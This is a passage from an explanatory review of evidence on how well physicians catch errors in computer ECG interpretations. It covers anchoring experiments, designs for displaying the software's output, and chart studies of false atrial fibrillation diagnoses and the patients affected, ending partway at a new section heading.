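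Finally, people in these experiments knew that someone would mark their answers, while a cardiologist working through a queue of reports to confirm or edit knows that probably nobody will. A laboratory can't reproduce those working conditions, and the difference is a reason to expect less checking on the ward than in Brno.

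## Changes to the display and order of reading that have been tested

If a printed diagnosis biases readers towards agreeing with it, a hospital could show it later, offer several diagnoses, show how certain the program is, or give the program's reasons. Researchers have tested all four on people reading ECGs, in small experiments that provide more evidence about accuracy than about reading time.

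### Covering the printout

The best-known advice comes from *Computerized ECG Interpretations* by Ken Grauer, who studied computer readings in primary care in the 1980s. He advises non-experts to cover the computer's report, write out or at least think through their own reading, and only then check it against each of the computer's statements. This gives them a second opinion that hasn't influenced their initial reading.

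Grauer lets experts look at the computer's printout before or after the tracing, because they use it mainly to save time. He says it tripled his reading speed, and that an experienced reader may need only two or three seconds to sign a tracing the computer reads as normal. He ignores the computer's interpretation whenever it gives a rhythm other than sinus.

Grauer's evidence for reading the electrocardiogram before the computer's interpretation is his own observation that less experienced readers do better when they make an honest attempt first. His exemption for experts is harder to defend, since wrong suggestions also misled very experienced radiologists reading mammograms. A reader who follows his rule of distrusting rhythms other than "normal sinus rhythm" could also miss an error when the computer reports that rhythm falsely.

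### The order of reading in Siena

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) compared two orders of reading in the Siena experiment already mentioned, in which a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time advised 44 readers on 20 ECGs with short case descriptions. Twenty-one readers, chosen at random, typed their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. The other 23 saw the AI's diagnosis together with the tracing.

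| Share of readings correct | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Own reading, before any advice | 45% | 66% |
| Own reading first, then revised after advice | 63% | 68% |
| Advice shown from the start | 83% | 82% |

Readers who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's finished below 70%, well behind the other group's 82%, which surprised the researchers. Copying the AI would have scored 70%, so the other group must have correctly diagnosed at least 40% of the tracings that the AI got wrong, and the readers who diagnosed first must have rejected some correct advice.

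Cabitza and colleagues suspect that these readers became attached to their first answers. Reading first may therefore replace anchoring on the computer's answer with anchoring on one's own. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) call this self-anchoring and report a lot of it among radiologists reading knee scans.

The size of the gap may be specific to this experiment. The group that saw the advice from the start never read the tracings unaided, so its readers may have been better to begin with, although the researchers balanced the groups for expertise. In a parallel experiment with 12 radiologists, the order made little difference when the advice came without an explanation. The radiologists scored 84% to 85% when they read before seeing the advice and 81% to 85% when they saw the advice first.

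### Whether the first answer survives

The main argument for having physicians read the electrocardiogram before seeing the computer's interpretation is that they judge it independently. Their judgement protects the patient only if they keep a correct reading when the computer's incorrect interpretation contradicts it.

The Siena figures conflict on how often readers made a mistake by changing their answer after seeing the AI's advice. Cabitza and colleagues write that the AI changed about 15 decisions in 100, and that just under half of those changes produced a mistake. Accuracy would then have barely improved. But *Five Degrees of Separation*, a reanalysis of the same data by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), puts the group's accuracy at 54% before the advice and 66% after it. If readers changed 15 answers in 100 and accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, at most one or two of those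 changes can have been harmful.

If the readers and the AI made their errors independently, the reader would have been right and the AI wrong in about 16 of every 100 readings. Readers gave up about seven of those 16 correct answers on the first account, and one or two on the second. The second account seems more likely because the accuracy figures in the two papers agree.

Evidence from outside cardiology is mixed too. The radiologists described earlier gave up a correct first answer for wrong advice about a third of the time, while the pathologists did so only 7% of the time. Reading first therefore can't guarantee that a correct judgement reaches the final report. It does create a record of the first answer if the hospital stores it, and Cabitza and colleagues recommend occasionally using this order to monitor the machine's influence and any loss of skill. Readers must make two decisions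 per tracing, although the second should be quick when they agree with the machine.

The 2025 reanalysis also simulated a stricter arrangement, in which readers never see the machine's diagnosis. If the first reader disagrees with the machine, a second reader decides, also without seeing it. Suppose each reader is right with probability *H*, the machine is right with probability *A*, and their errors are independent. The final answer is then right with probability

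*HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*

The first term covers cases where the first reader and the machine are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second reader sides with that one. With the Siena values of 0.54 and 0.70, the formula gives 64% and the simulation gave 63%, both worse than the machine alone.

More accurate readers would change this result. If cardiologists are right 95% of the time and the machine 87%, the formula gives an accuracy of 98.5%. The true figure would be lower because real errors overlap. The hospital would also need a second cardiologist for about one tracing in six, but this arrangement scored best in the reanalysis for knee scans, spinal X-rays and endoscopy, so it is worth testing with the people who sign official ECG reports.

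### Four diagnoses in place of one

In the last round of the Brno experiment, Novotny and colleagues gave the fellows four diagnoses for each tracing and asked them to pick the correct one. A list should weaken anchoring because no single answer stands out and the reader has to compare the options. The odds of a correct reading were 4.43 times as high as with a single wrong suggestion, which implies an accuracy of about 70%. The earlier estimate for readings with no suggestion was 42%.

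Much of this gain could come from the multiple-choice format. A fellow who can diagnose 42% of tracings unaided, and on the rest rules out two of the four answers before guessing, will score 71% on average. The list round also came last for everyone, so the fellows were seeing the same tracings for the third time. Every list contained the correct diagnosis, so the experiment did not test what readers do when all the machine's suggestions are wrong.

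Novotny and colleagues thought the list made the fellows more careful, because their confidence matched their accuracy better. The evidence for this is weak, since the correlation between confidence and accuracy for cardiology fellows was 0.23 with the list and 0.21 with no suggestion. For the others, it was 0.18 with the list and 0.21 with no suggestion.

Whether a list is better than a single diagnosis depends on how often the single diagnosis is right. The fellows were about 86% accurate with a correct suggestion and 35% accurate with a wrong one, so the two displays do equally well when the machine is right about 70% of the time. With a machine that is right 88% of the time, like Shah and Rubin's, a single suggestion would give an accuracy of about 80%, and a list would lower it by roughly ten points. For the paced tracings in New York, where only a quarter of the machine's statements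 needed no revision, a single suggestion would give about 47%, and a list would help a lot if it included the correct rhythm. These estimates are rough because they apply the fellows' reactions to quite different tracings, but they support using lists for the kinds of tracing that the machine often misreads.

The researchers did not time the fellows, but comparing four diagnoses presumably takes longer than confirming one. Novotny and colleagues also propose printing a likelihood beside each diagnosis, but did not test this.

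### A certainty score

Displaying the certainty of a computer's diagnosis could help readers recognize when to doubt it. In *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues tested this idea in a 2019 online survey of 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff. Participants judged whether each of 36 ECGs showed a STEMI, a type of heart attack. A third did, a third were normal and a third were borderline. Most were shown with a percentage for the computer's certainty of a STEMI, which the researchers had generated at random within a low, medium or high range.

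Knoery and colleagues conclude that the score improved accuracy, with an odds ratio of 1.063 (p = 0.004). Their own counts point the other way. Participants were right in 1,868 of 2,535 readings with a score, or 73.7%. They were right in 2,442 of all 3,262 readings, which leaves 574 of 727, or 79.0%, without one. A standard test on these counts also gives p = 0.004, so the researchers probably reversed the direction of the effect. Their odds ratios for each level of certainty, converted to percentages, fit the counts:

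| Certainty of a STEMI | Readings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 727 | 79% |
| Low (0–20%) | 815 | 81% |
| Medium (30–60%) | 906 | 75% |
| High (80–100%) | 814 | 65% |

Each number of readings is very close to a multiple of 91, which suggests that every participant saw the same score on the same tracing. The nine tracings with a high score may simply have been harder than the eight with none, so the results don't establish that a high score makes readers careless. Participants also did about as well with a misleading score as with a correct one (p = 0.62), which is odd if the scores were swaying them. The survey did not record how long participants took, so it is unknown whether a low score made anyone look longer.

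A random number is also a poor substitute for a real certainty score, which would be useful if it were low on the kinds of tracings the program often misreads. *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) tested a real score, from a neural network for detecting cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Six cardiologists read 403 ECGs unaided and then again with the network's probability and diagnosis, and their performance improved. Some of the improvement may have come from reading the ECGs twice.

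### Explanations and markings

An explanation could reduce anchoring by giving the reader something to check against the tracing. In Siena, the readers received a written explanation after the AI's diagnosis and could change their answer again. A cardiologist had written all the explanations and had deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant, but the readers believed that the AI had produced them.

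The explanations barely affected accuracy. Among those who had read first, accuracy rose from 63% to 67% for novices and from 68% to 69% for experts. The other group did not improve. But the explanations significantly increased automation bias among those who had read first, making them less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

*Painting the black box white* suggests why. Readers who rated the explanations more highly changed their minds more often for the better (a correlation of 0.52) and perhaps also for the worse (0.39, p = 0.077). But readers did not rate correct explanations significantly higher than wrong ones. All five simple tracings had correct explanations, while eight of the 15 harder ones, where readers most needed help, had faulty explanations. Real software may well also give less reliable explanations for harder tracings.

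Another approach is to mark the relevant parts of the tracing. Grundgeiger and colleagues also tried this with their 23 physicians in Germany. With the markings, the physicians spent 50% of their viewing time on those parts, up from 31%. Accuracy was 66% with the markings and 56% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the physicians found the markings distracting and hard to ignore. A clinician interviewed for *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024) similarly worried that highlighting one area means neglecting another.

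Markings did better in a preregistered experiment summarised by the website OwnYourAI, improving accuracy more than three other kinds of support. Clinicians in that experiment felt most competent and secure when they read the tracing first and got support afterwards, so they might accept that order even if it doesn't make them more accurate. The markings in Germany were always right, but a mark over the wrong wave could do more harm than a wrong phrase at the top of the page, because it also draws the reader's attention to the wrong place.

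### Showing the statement only on some tracings

If the machine is better than the reader on some tracings and worse on others, the display could vary with the tracing. *Advancing Medical Decision-Making through Human-AI Collaboration* (Goutier, Dege and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 58 people, including 25 paramedics, who each classified 16 single-lead ECGs. A simulated AI's suggestion was hidden, available on request, shown automatically, or already filled in as the answer. For half the participants, the researchers matched the display to the tracing, making the suggestion more prominent where they expected the AI to do better than people. The other half got the same displays at random.

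Accuracy was 52.4% with matching and 43.5% without it (p = 0.0035). On the difficult tracings, accuracy was 29.3% with matching and 20.3% without it, so these participants were much weaker readers than the cardiologists who sign reports. The researchers identified the difficult tracings through a pilot study, but a hospital would have to predict the difficulty of each new patient's tracing.

Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest showing decision support only on request, so that physicians can first read the tracing in their usual way, but they did not test this. A hospital could also hide rhythm statements on paced tracings, where the software is often wrong. The software would first have to detect the pacemaker, however, and it missed one in ten in the New York audit.

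## False atrial fibrillation that passed review, and what happened to patients

The experiments on display and reading order score readers' answers, and most stop before anyone treats a patient. Other researchers study real errors. They collect ECGs that a computer labelled "atrial fibrillation", reread them, and search the charts of the mislabelled patients to see whether a physician corrected the label and, if not, what happened next. False atrial fibrillation suits this method because it often leads to an anticoagulant prescription, which is easy to find in a chart.

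### The 2004 review

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled atrial fibrillation and found that 442 (19%) were mislabelled. These came from 382 of the 1,085 patients (35%). The percentage is higher for patients than for ECGs because patients who really had atrial fibrillation tended to have several correctly labelled ECGs, while the 382 averaged little more than one mislabelled ECG each. For a physician looking at a patient's first "atrial fibrillation" printout, the risk that it was false was probably closer to 35% than to 19%.

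The ordering physician failed to correct the error for 92 of the 382 patients (24%). Of these patients, 90 had unnecessary tests and 39 received inappropriate treatment, including antiarrhythmic drugs and anticoagulants. Physicians gave 43 of the 92 a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation. Because this kind comes and goes, a normal ECG the following year does not contradict the diagnosis, which makes it hard to remove.

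Bogun and colleagues report that 10% of all 382 patients received inappropriate treatment and 11% received a false final diagnosis. Among the 92 whose physician let the error stand, the figures were 42% and 47%. The error did not become the final diagnosis in about half of these 92, but nearly all of them had already had needless tests.

*Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, a 2025 editorial published by the Brazilian Society of Cardiology, describes a 2004 study that is almost certainly Bogun's, but gives much worse figures. It says that physicians left more than two-thirds of false "atrial fibrillation" readings uncorrected and that one-third led to inappropriate drugs. The abstract of the 2004 paper gives 24% and 10%, so the editorial overstates the share left uncorrected almost threefold. The passage cites two papers on how people monitor automated systems, one of them in a flight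 simulator, and Bogun's paper is not in the editorial's reference list. The editorialists may have swapped the corrected and uncorrected shares, since physicians corrected 76% of the false readings, which is more than two-thirds.

### Who catches the error

*Accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation by cardiologists in the setting of incorrect computer analysis* (Anh, Krishnan and Bogun, 2006) follows this up by comparing correction rates by the reader's role. Cardiologists who had ordered the ECG corrected 94% of the computer's errors, overreading cardiologists 72%, and ordering physicians from other specialties 71%.

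The 76% that Bogun and colleagues found for all ordering physicians falls between 71% and 94%, as it should. If both papers describe the same patients, cardiologists ordered the ECG for about one in five of them, or roughly 80 people. With that many patients, chance is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between the two groups of cardiologists.

Correction rates are lower outside the hospital. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, studied all 31 primary care centres in a Swedish region of about 200,000 people. Over six months in 2016, the centres recorded ECGs from 13,011 patients, and a University of Glasgow program printed "atrial fibrillation" or "atrial flutter" for 988 adults. Expert readers judged the statement false for 89 of them (9.0%). The program was wrong much more often about flutter (27 of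 80 statements) than about fibrillation (62 of 908).

The charts contained the primary care physician's own reading for 77 of the 89 patients. The physician had corrected the machine in 41 cases (53%) and accepted its error in 36. Because the other 12 readings are missing, the correction rate for all 89 patients could be anywhere from 46% to 60%. In nine cases the physician asked a cardiologist, who corrected the error every time. If those nine are among the 41, the primary care physicians caught 32 of the remaining 68 errors on their own, or 47%.

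Primary care physicians did even worse in an older experiment with simulated cases by Hillson and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues cite. The experiment included two ECGs with a wrong rhythm statement. Only 24% of the physicians corrected one, and 10% corrected the other. Two tracings are too few to show how physicians do in general, and these two may have been unusually difficult.

Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, found the highest overall correction rate, 92%. Two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs and found 98 on which the machine had falsely reported atrial fibrillation and 119 on which it had missed it. Only 17 of these 217 errors (7.8%) remained uncorrected. But Bae and colleagues also counted an error as corrected if a repeat recording gave the right answer, so some of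 the corrections came from the machine rather than from physicians.

Lindow and colleagues give the correction rate in that study as 85%. Both figures can be right if 15 of the 17 uncorrected errors were false reports of atrial fibrillation, because 83 of 98 is 85%. The table uses the lower figure, which is closer to those in the other studies.

| Who checked the machine statement | Study | False statements corrected |
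|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists who had ordered the ECG | Anh and colleagues | 94% |
| Ordering physicians, or a repeat ECG | Bae and colleagues | 85% |
| Ordering physicians of all specialties | Bogun and colleagues | 76% |
| Overreading cardiologists | Anh and colleagues | 72% |
| Ordering physicians other than cardiologists | Anh and colleagues | 71% |
| Primary care physicians | Lindow and colleagues | 53% |

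Physicians can correct a small share of the software's errors and still leave few patients with a false diagnosis. In Sweden, 899 patients had the rhythm the software reported, and physicians accepted a false report in another 36, so about 4% of the diagnoses were false after review. In the 2004 study, about 700 patients had a correct diagnosis and 92 kept a false one, so about 12% were false. The Swedish physicians corrected a smaller share of the errors than those in the 2004 study, but their software had made far fewer.

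### Errors in confirmed reports

In *Erroneous electrocardiographic interpretations and its clinical implications* (2023), an electrophysiologist, a cardiologist who specialises in heart rhythm, reread 4,969 emergency department ECGs that already had a confirmed diagnosis. The diagnosis was wrong on 101 of them (2.0%), and 59 of those 101 errors were false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. Atrial fibrillation had been confirmed on 2,282 ECGs, so 2.6% of those diagnoses were false.

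The sample excluded errors that physicians had already caught, so this design allows only a rough estimate of the correction rate. If 7% of the machine's atrial fibrillation statements were originally false, as in Sweden, physicians must have corrected about 64% of them to leave 2.6%. If 15% were false, as in Poon's audit in New York, they must have corrected about 85%. The 64% rate is somewhat below those in the hospital studies in the table, and the 85% rate is well within their range. The estimate ignores any atrial fibrillation that the machine missed and a physician added.

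*Consult requests by emergency department (ED) or medical teams* (Stoneman, Colbert and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 requests made to a cardiology nurse practitioner at a Dublin hospital over six months. Nearly all were for what the referring clinicians believed was confirmed atrial fibrillation, but the nurse judged the machine's report a false positive in 19 of the 21. Because the audit covered only referred cases, it does not measure the machine's overall error rate, and the short abstract does not explain why a service for atrial fibrillation saw so little of it. The audit does establish that clinicians accepted the machine's error at least 19 times in six months, and that a nurse with specialist training caught it.

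### Does knowing the patient explain the 94%?

Anh, Krishnan and Bogun attributed the ordering cardiologists' higher rate to their knowledge of the patient. Both groups of cardiologists had similar training, so differences in their situations presumably account for most of the gap. But ordering cardiologists also differ from overreading ones in workload, in responsibility for what happens next, and in the kind of patients whose tracings they read.

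Knowing the patient is not enough, since the other ordering physicians had also met their patients and corrected only 71% of the errors. The primary care physicians in Sweden, some of whom had probably known their patients for years, corrected 53%. The history was often little help to them, because nearly half of the misdiagnosed patients had come for a scheduled routine visit and only 3% had come because of palpitations. In the experiment with written case descriptions, the descriptions also did little to help residents read abnormal rhythms.

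Eklund Gustafsson and others later photographed 980 of the Swedish ECGs and had an AI program called PMcardio reread them. *Improving Arrhythmia Diagnostics in Primary Care* reports that the program removed the false diagnosis from 84% of the 89 misread tracings, but also removed a true one from 2% of the patients who had the arrhythmia. Because the program worked from photographs, the evidence needed to correct most of these errors was on the page. In one example from the original study, movement of the patient's left leg had produced waves that the software misread as flutter. Lead I, which compares only the two arms, did not show these waves.

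Workload is another plausible explanation. A cardiologist who orders an ECG looks at one tracing and has to decide what to do about it, while an overreader works through a queue and may have nobody waiting for the answer. The nine Swedish consultations fit this explanation, since a cardiologist will look carefully at a doubtful tracing when a colleague asks about it. But they are weak evidence, because a reader who normally corrects 72% of errors would correct all nine by chance about one time in 19, and the colleague may have described the patient when asking.

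Case mix probably explains some of the gap, but it would have to differ extremely to explain all of it. If cardiologists corrected 95% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones, whatever their role, the overreaders' 72% correction rate would mean that about half of the machine errors they saw were easy. For the ordering cardiologists to reach 94%, 98% of the errors they saw would have to be easy. Their patients may well have had more old tracings for comparison, but it is hard to see why the machine's mistakes on those patients would have been so much more obvious.

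Ordering physicians also have more time to correct a mistake. An overreader gives one answer, but an ordering physician can repeat the ECG, watch the bedside monitor, or read the overreader's correction when it arrives. Because a chart review may credit the final answer to the ordering physician, some of what looks like knowledge of the patient could just be the result of having another chance to interpret the rhythm.

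Comparing two cardiologists who read the same misread tracings in equal time, one with the patient's chart and one without, would settle much of this. Until someone does that, the 2006 figures show at most that expertise works much better at the point of care than in later review of queued tracings. Knowledge of the patient is probably one of several reasons.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many errors get past both reviews. If an ordering physician outside cardiology misses 29% of the errors and the overreading cardiologist independently misses 28%, about 8% get past both. If they miss the same errors, the overread catches almost nothing extra and 28% get through. The actual share is somewhere in between, and it is unlikely to be near 8% because both readers start from the same printout.

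### Drugs, tests and bleeding

In Sweden the error led physicians to start an anticoagulant in 12 patients, a beta-blocker in one and digoxin, which slows the heart rate, in another. They sent ten patients to an emergency department and five to an internal medicine clinic, and referred one for cardioversion, a procedure that restores a normal rhythm, usually with an electric shock. Others had heart ultrasounds or wore a portable recorder. Physicians had accepted the error in 36 patients, so the 12 given anticoagulants were a third of them, not far below the 42% in the 2004 study who received some inappropriate treatment. An accepted false diagnosis therefore seems to lead to drugs in about four cases out of ten, in or out of hospital.

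None of the 12 had a major bleed, according to their charts, but 12 patients are too few to estimate the risk with any confidence. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year on anticoagulants. At that rate, if all 12 took the drug for a full year, the expected number of bleeds would be 0.3 to 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would be 60% to 70%.

Sweden has about fifty times as many people as this region. If the error rate were the same nationwide, primary care physicians would wrongly start about 1,200 people a year on anticoagulants, and 35 to 50 of them would have a major bleed within the first year of treatment, though a few would have bled without the drugs. For patients who really have atrial fibrillation, a lower risk of stroke usually justifies the risk of bleeding, but these patients would take that risk for little or no benefit.

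Bae and colleagues found inappropriate tests and treatments but no serious consequences among their 17 uncorrected errors. In the 2023 emergency department study, physicians inappropriately gave a beta-blocker in 20 of the 101 misread cases and an anticoagulant in seven, and 42 of the cases used a cardiologist's time. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, the review of research up to 2002, also found that misread ECGs seldom harmed patients. These findings are consistent with a low risk per error, but the studies included so few affected patients that they could easily have missed a serious complication that occurs in one patient out of fifty.

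A false "atrial fibrillation" can also hide the patient's actual condition. Most of the 89 Swedish patients were in sinus rhythm, often with premature beats, the usual source of this error. But six had second-degree atrioventricular block. Beta-blockers, a common treatment for atrial fibrillation, can worsen this block by slowing conduction further. Another patient had ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the lower chambers that can be dangerous. Lindow and colleagues counted the treatments patients received because of the false diagnosis, but not those they missed.

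One proposed safeguard is to use Sweden's regional anticoagulation services, to which physicians refer every patient who starts an anticoagulant. A skilled reader there could check the ECG before treatment goes on for years. This would focus the expert's time on the patients with the most to lose from a false diagnosis. It would not help patients whose atrial fibrillation the machine had missed, since they would never reach the service.

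### What the charts leave out

Most of this research leaves out those missed patients. Bogun and colleagues and Lindow and colleagues both started with ECGs that the machine had labeled atrial fibrillation, so neither study could include a patient with atrial fibrillation whose printout read "sinus rhythm". Such patients may be as common as false alarms. If the software in Sweden missed 9.2% of cases, the rate in Poon's audit, about 90 patients would have gone home with atrial fibrillation that the machine had not reported, compared with the 89 who had a false report. These missed patients risk a stroke that an anticoagulant might have prevented.

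Bae and colleagues did look for missed cases, and if the 85% and 92% figures fit together as suggested above, all but two of their 119 missed cases were eventually corrected. A health centre should not expect to do as well, because the patients in that study had an average of 2.6 ECGs each that showed atrial fibrillation or that the machine labelled as such. A miss on one recording could therefore often be caught on another, which is not possible when someone has a single ECG at a routine visit.

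Charts also record corrections unevenly. A physician who sees that the printout is wrong may write nothing, and is then either left out of the count or counted as having accepted the error. Another may copy "atrial fibrillation" into the notes but decide against treatment because he doubts it. A chart also cannot show whether the machine caused the mistake. Tsai's residents often made the same error as the machine without having seen its statement, so some of the 36 Swedish physicians would probably have diagnosed atrial fibrillation without the computer's reading.

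The experts who reread the tracings can establish only that ten seconds of recording do not show atrial fibrillation. A few of the patients whose diagnoses they judged false may have had it at another time, such as the week before.

Long-term harm is the largest gap in the evidence. Lindow and colleagues note that a diagnosis tends to "stick" to a patient and affect later care, and a review of charts from a few years will miss most of those effects. A patient with a false history of atrial fibrillation may restart an anticoagulant after an operation, or bleed at a hospital whose records the researchers never see. Of the 12 Swedish patients who began treatment by mistake, five later received a correct diagnosis, either at a follow-up visit or from the anticoagulation service. Lindow and colleagues report no correction for the other seven.

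## What records of physicians' edits show

Chart reviews depend on experts rereading tracings one at a time, so most cover a few hundred misread ECGs at most. A hospital's ECG database allows much larger studies with little effort. If it keeps both the machine's statements and the report the physician signed, a computer can compare the two texts for every ECG over many years. The comparison shows what physicians changed, but not whether they were right to change it or should have changed the reports they left alone.

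### Thirteen years at Cedars-Sinai

Chiu and colleagues compared 159,630 reports from GE's 12SL program with the final versions that 104 physicians at Cedars-Sinai signed between 2011 and 2023. The physicians edited 49,889 of the program's reports, or 31.3%.

| Period | Reports in the sample | Edited | Most common 12SL version (share of reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | 20 (62%) |
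| 2013–14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 22 (44%) |
| 2015–16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 22 (88%) |
| 2017–18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 22 (72%) |
| 2019–20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 22 (65%) |
| 2021–22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | 23 (51%) |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | 23 (98%) |

The edit rate reported by Chiu and colleagues fell by more than half, but it rose twice along the way, and the larger rise came while the hospital was moving to a newer version of the program. Better software, which they suggest may explain the overall decline, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

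Version 22 read 8,489 of the 9,600 ECGs from 2015–16. Even if physicians edited all of the other 1,111 reports, they edited at least 41% of version 22's. In 2019–20 the same version read 7,784 ECGs, and physicians edited about 2,600 reports in all, so they edited at most 33% of version 22's. Because the program was the same, the drop must have come from changes in the patients, the physicians or the physicians' habits. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for staff turnover or changes in the hospital's practices.

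### Whose edits these were

The hospital recorded 769,088 resting ECGs in those years, and the study used about one in five. Chiu and colleagues excluded every report that no physician had reviewed. That makes sense in a study of edits, but any machine errors in those reports went unchecked.

The researchers also excluded physicians who changed something in more than 95% of their reports, some of whom presumably reworded the machine's text for style. Excluding them lowers the edit rate, and the researchers describe no similar exclusion for physicians who changed almost nothing.

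A few physicians read most of the hospital's ECGs, while the median physician in the study contributed 177. To keep the busiest readers from dominating the sample, Chiu and colleagues took a random 10,000 reports from each of the top eight. Those eight still supplied half of the sample, and their share in the hospital was larger. The sample's 31.3% edit rate is therefore not the hospital's actual rate, and it could shift noticeably if two or three physicians changed their habits.

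Physicians with less than 15 years' experience edited 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years edited 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years edited 28.4%. Chiu and colleagues say that the most senior physicians edited more than less experienced ones, and they suggest that experience may bring closer scrutiny or more confidence in overruling the software. But the mid-career group edited far more than the most senior one. Its rate could reflect the habits of a few high-volume readers rather than experience. For example, if two readers contributed half of the group's reports and edited 55% of them, while the others edited 28% of theirs, the group's rate would be 41.5%.

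The study counted any difference in the text as an edit. Physicians typed their changes freely, so rewording a phrase counted as much as adding a heart block the computer had missed. Studies that count edits more narrowly report much lower figures. In Poon's study, cardiologists revised 13.1% of rhythm statements, and the emergency medicine study that Smith summarised found clinically important changes to 6.1% of ECGs that the computer had labelled normal.

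Other results also hint that many of the edits at Cedars-Sinai were minor. The rate was 32.1% on general wards and 33.8% in intensive care, where one would expect more of the abnormal tracings that the software misreads. It was about 32% for ECGs recorded outside working hours and 30% for the others. (Those are the hours of recording, so the difference is no evidence about tired readers.)

### What physicians took out and put in

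Chiu and colleagues also tracked which of 69 diagnostic terms physicians deleted or added. Their percentages cover only the edited reports. For example, the machine reports with "sinus rhythm" (25,363) and without it (24,526) add up to the 49,889 edited reports. Terms on reports that physicians signed unchanged do not count as kept, so the deletion rates are higher than they would be across all reports.

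Physicians deleted pacemaker terms at the highest rate, removing them from 58.2% of the edited reports that had them (659 of 1,133). This rate excludes reports that physicians signed unchanged. If the machine had also printed a pacemaker term on 2,000 of those, the overall deletion rate would be 21%.

The additions are better evidence of a fault in the software. Physicians added "Electronic ventricular pacemaker" to 1,826 of the edited reports and removed it from 236, which raised the number of reports with the phrase from 446 to 2,036. The software had used the other three pacemaker terms on the list at most 687 times, so at least 1,139 of the additions were to reports on which it had used none of the listed pacemaker terms. The software may have described the pacing in other words on some of these reports. Still, the pattern fits the Belgian test of GE's program, in which nearly all the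 errors on paced rhythms were failures to report them.

These additions also count in favour of the overread, since physicians at this hospital noticed many omissions, although it is not known how many they missed.

Physicians deleted heart attack diagnoses more often than they added them. They removed "inferior infarct" from 32.0% of the edited reports that had it and "anterior infarct" from 44.6%. Across all terms related to ischaemia, they made 7,290 deletions and only 869 additions. The software may report old heart attacks too readily, or physicians may find it easier to strike out a printed diagnosis than to supply a missing one. They edited rhythm in both directions, adding "sinus rhythm" to 1,619 reports and deleting it from 1,245. They kept "undetermined rhythm" on fewer than one in five of the edited reports that had it.

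Physicians added "prolonged QT interval" more often than any other term, on 2,565 reports. Chiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the software under-reports the condition. They may be right, but physicians are not reliable judges of the QT interval, so some of the additions could be new errors. *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development* describes an experiment in which Viskin and colleagues asked physicians around the world to judge the QT interval on four ECGs, two normal and two from patients with an inherited long QT. Among QT specialists, 96% classified the tracings correctly, compared with 62% of arrhythmia specialists and less than 42% of other cardiologists.

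### One edit rate, several explanations

Let *m* be the share of machine reports that are wrong, *c* the correction rate (the share of those that the physician corrects), and *u* the share of correct reports that the physician edits anyway. The edit rate is then

*mc* + (1 − *m*)*u*

An edit log gives only the total. The 2023 rate of about 18% is compatible with very different hospitals:

| Machine reports wrong (*m*) | Wrong reports corrected (*c*) | Correct reports edited anyway (*u*) | Edit rate | Signed reports with an uncorrected error |
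|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 100% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| 30% | 60% | 0% | 18% | 12% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 10% | 0% | 20% | 18% | 10% |

The last row shows an extreme case, a department that rewords a fifth of the correct reports and catches no errors. A correction rate of 60% is more realistic. The Swedish primary care physicians studied by Lindow and colleagues corrected at most that share of false reports of atrial fibrillation or flutter, leaving 36 of 89 uncorrected.

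Accuracy audits do little to narrow the range. In Guglin and Thatai's audit, cardiologists disagreed with 9.9% of machine readings. If that were the error rate at Cedars-Sinai in 2023, nearly half of the edits there would have been unnecessary even if physicians caught every error. If the rate were the 39.5% that Kraik and colleagues reported, physicians would have corrected at most 47% of the errors. Both audits used other patients, and the second used another manufacturer's machine, so neither figure may apply to Cedars-Sinai.

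The fall from 42.2% to 18.4% is just as ambiguous. If physicians made no needless edits and corrected every error, it would mean that the software's error rate had dropped by more than half. If the error rate had instead stayed at its 2011–12 level of 42.2%, the share of errors that physicians corrected would have dropped from 100% to 44%. It is also possible that neither rate changed. If 13% of machine reports were wrong throughout and physicians corrected three-quarters of them, a drop in needless edits from 37% to 10% of correct reports would produce the whole decline, and patients would be no better or worse off.

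Version 22's edit rate fell between 2015–16 and 2019–20. If the hospital's patients were much the same in both periods, the version's error rate should have been too, so the fall came from physicians correcting fewer errors, making fewer needless edits, or both.

Needless edits can vary enough to matter. *Performance of the computer and physician in the analysis of the electrocardiogram* (2013), a blog post from Alpha Architect, an investment firm interested in how experts compare with models, summarises an older paper in which physicians disagreed with the computer on 42% of good recordings. It attributes 13% to physicians' mistakes and another 13% to differing criteria. About a quarter of the disagreements were therefore not plainly the computer's fault if those figures are shares of the disagreements, or about three-fifths if they are shares of the recordings.

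Readers also differ in how often they enter a diagnosis. In the SAFER study, which screened people for atrial fibrillation, two cardiologists reviewed the same 190 participants, who had recorded 15,258 single-lead ECGs. According to *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, one cardiologist assigned a diagnosis to 1,996 recordings and the other to 4,411. If a hospital replaced a reader who enters many diagnoses with one who enters few, the number of edits in its log could fall steeply even though the software had not changed and the new reader was perhaps just as vigilant.

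### Rereading the reports that nobody changed

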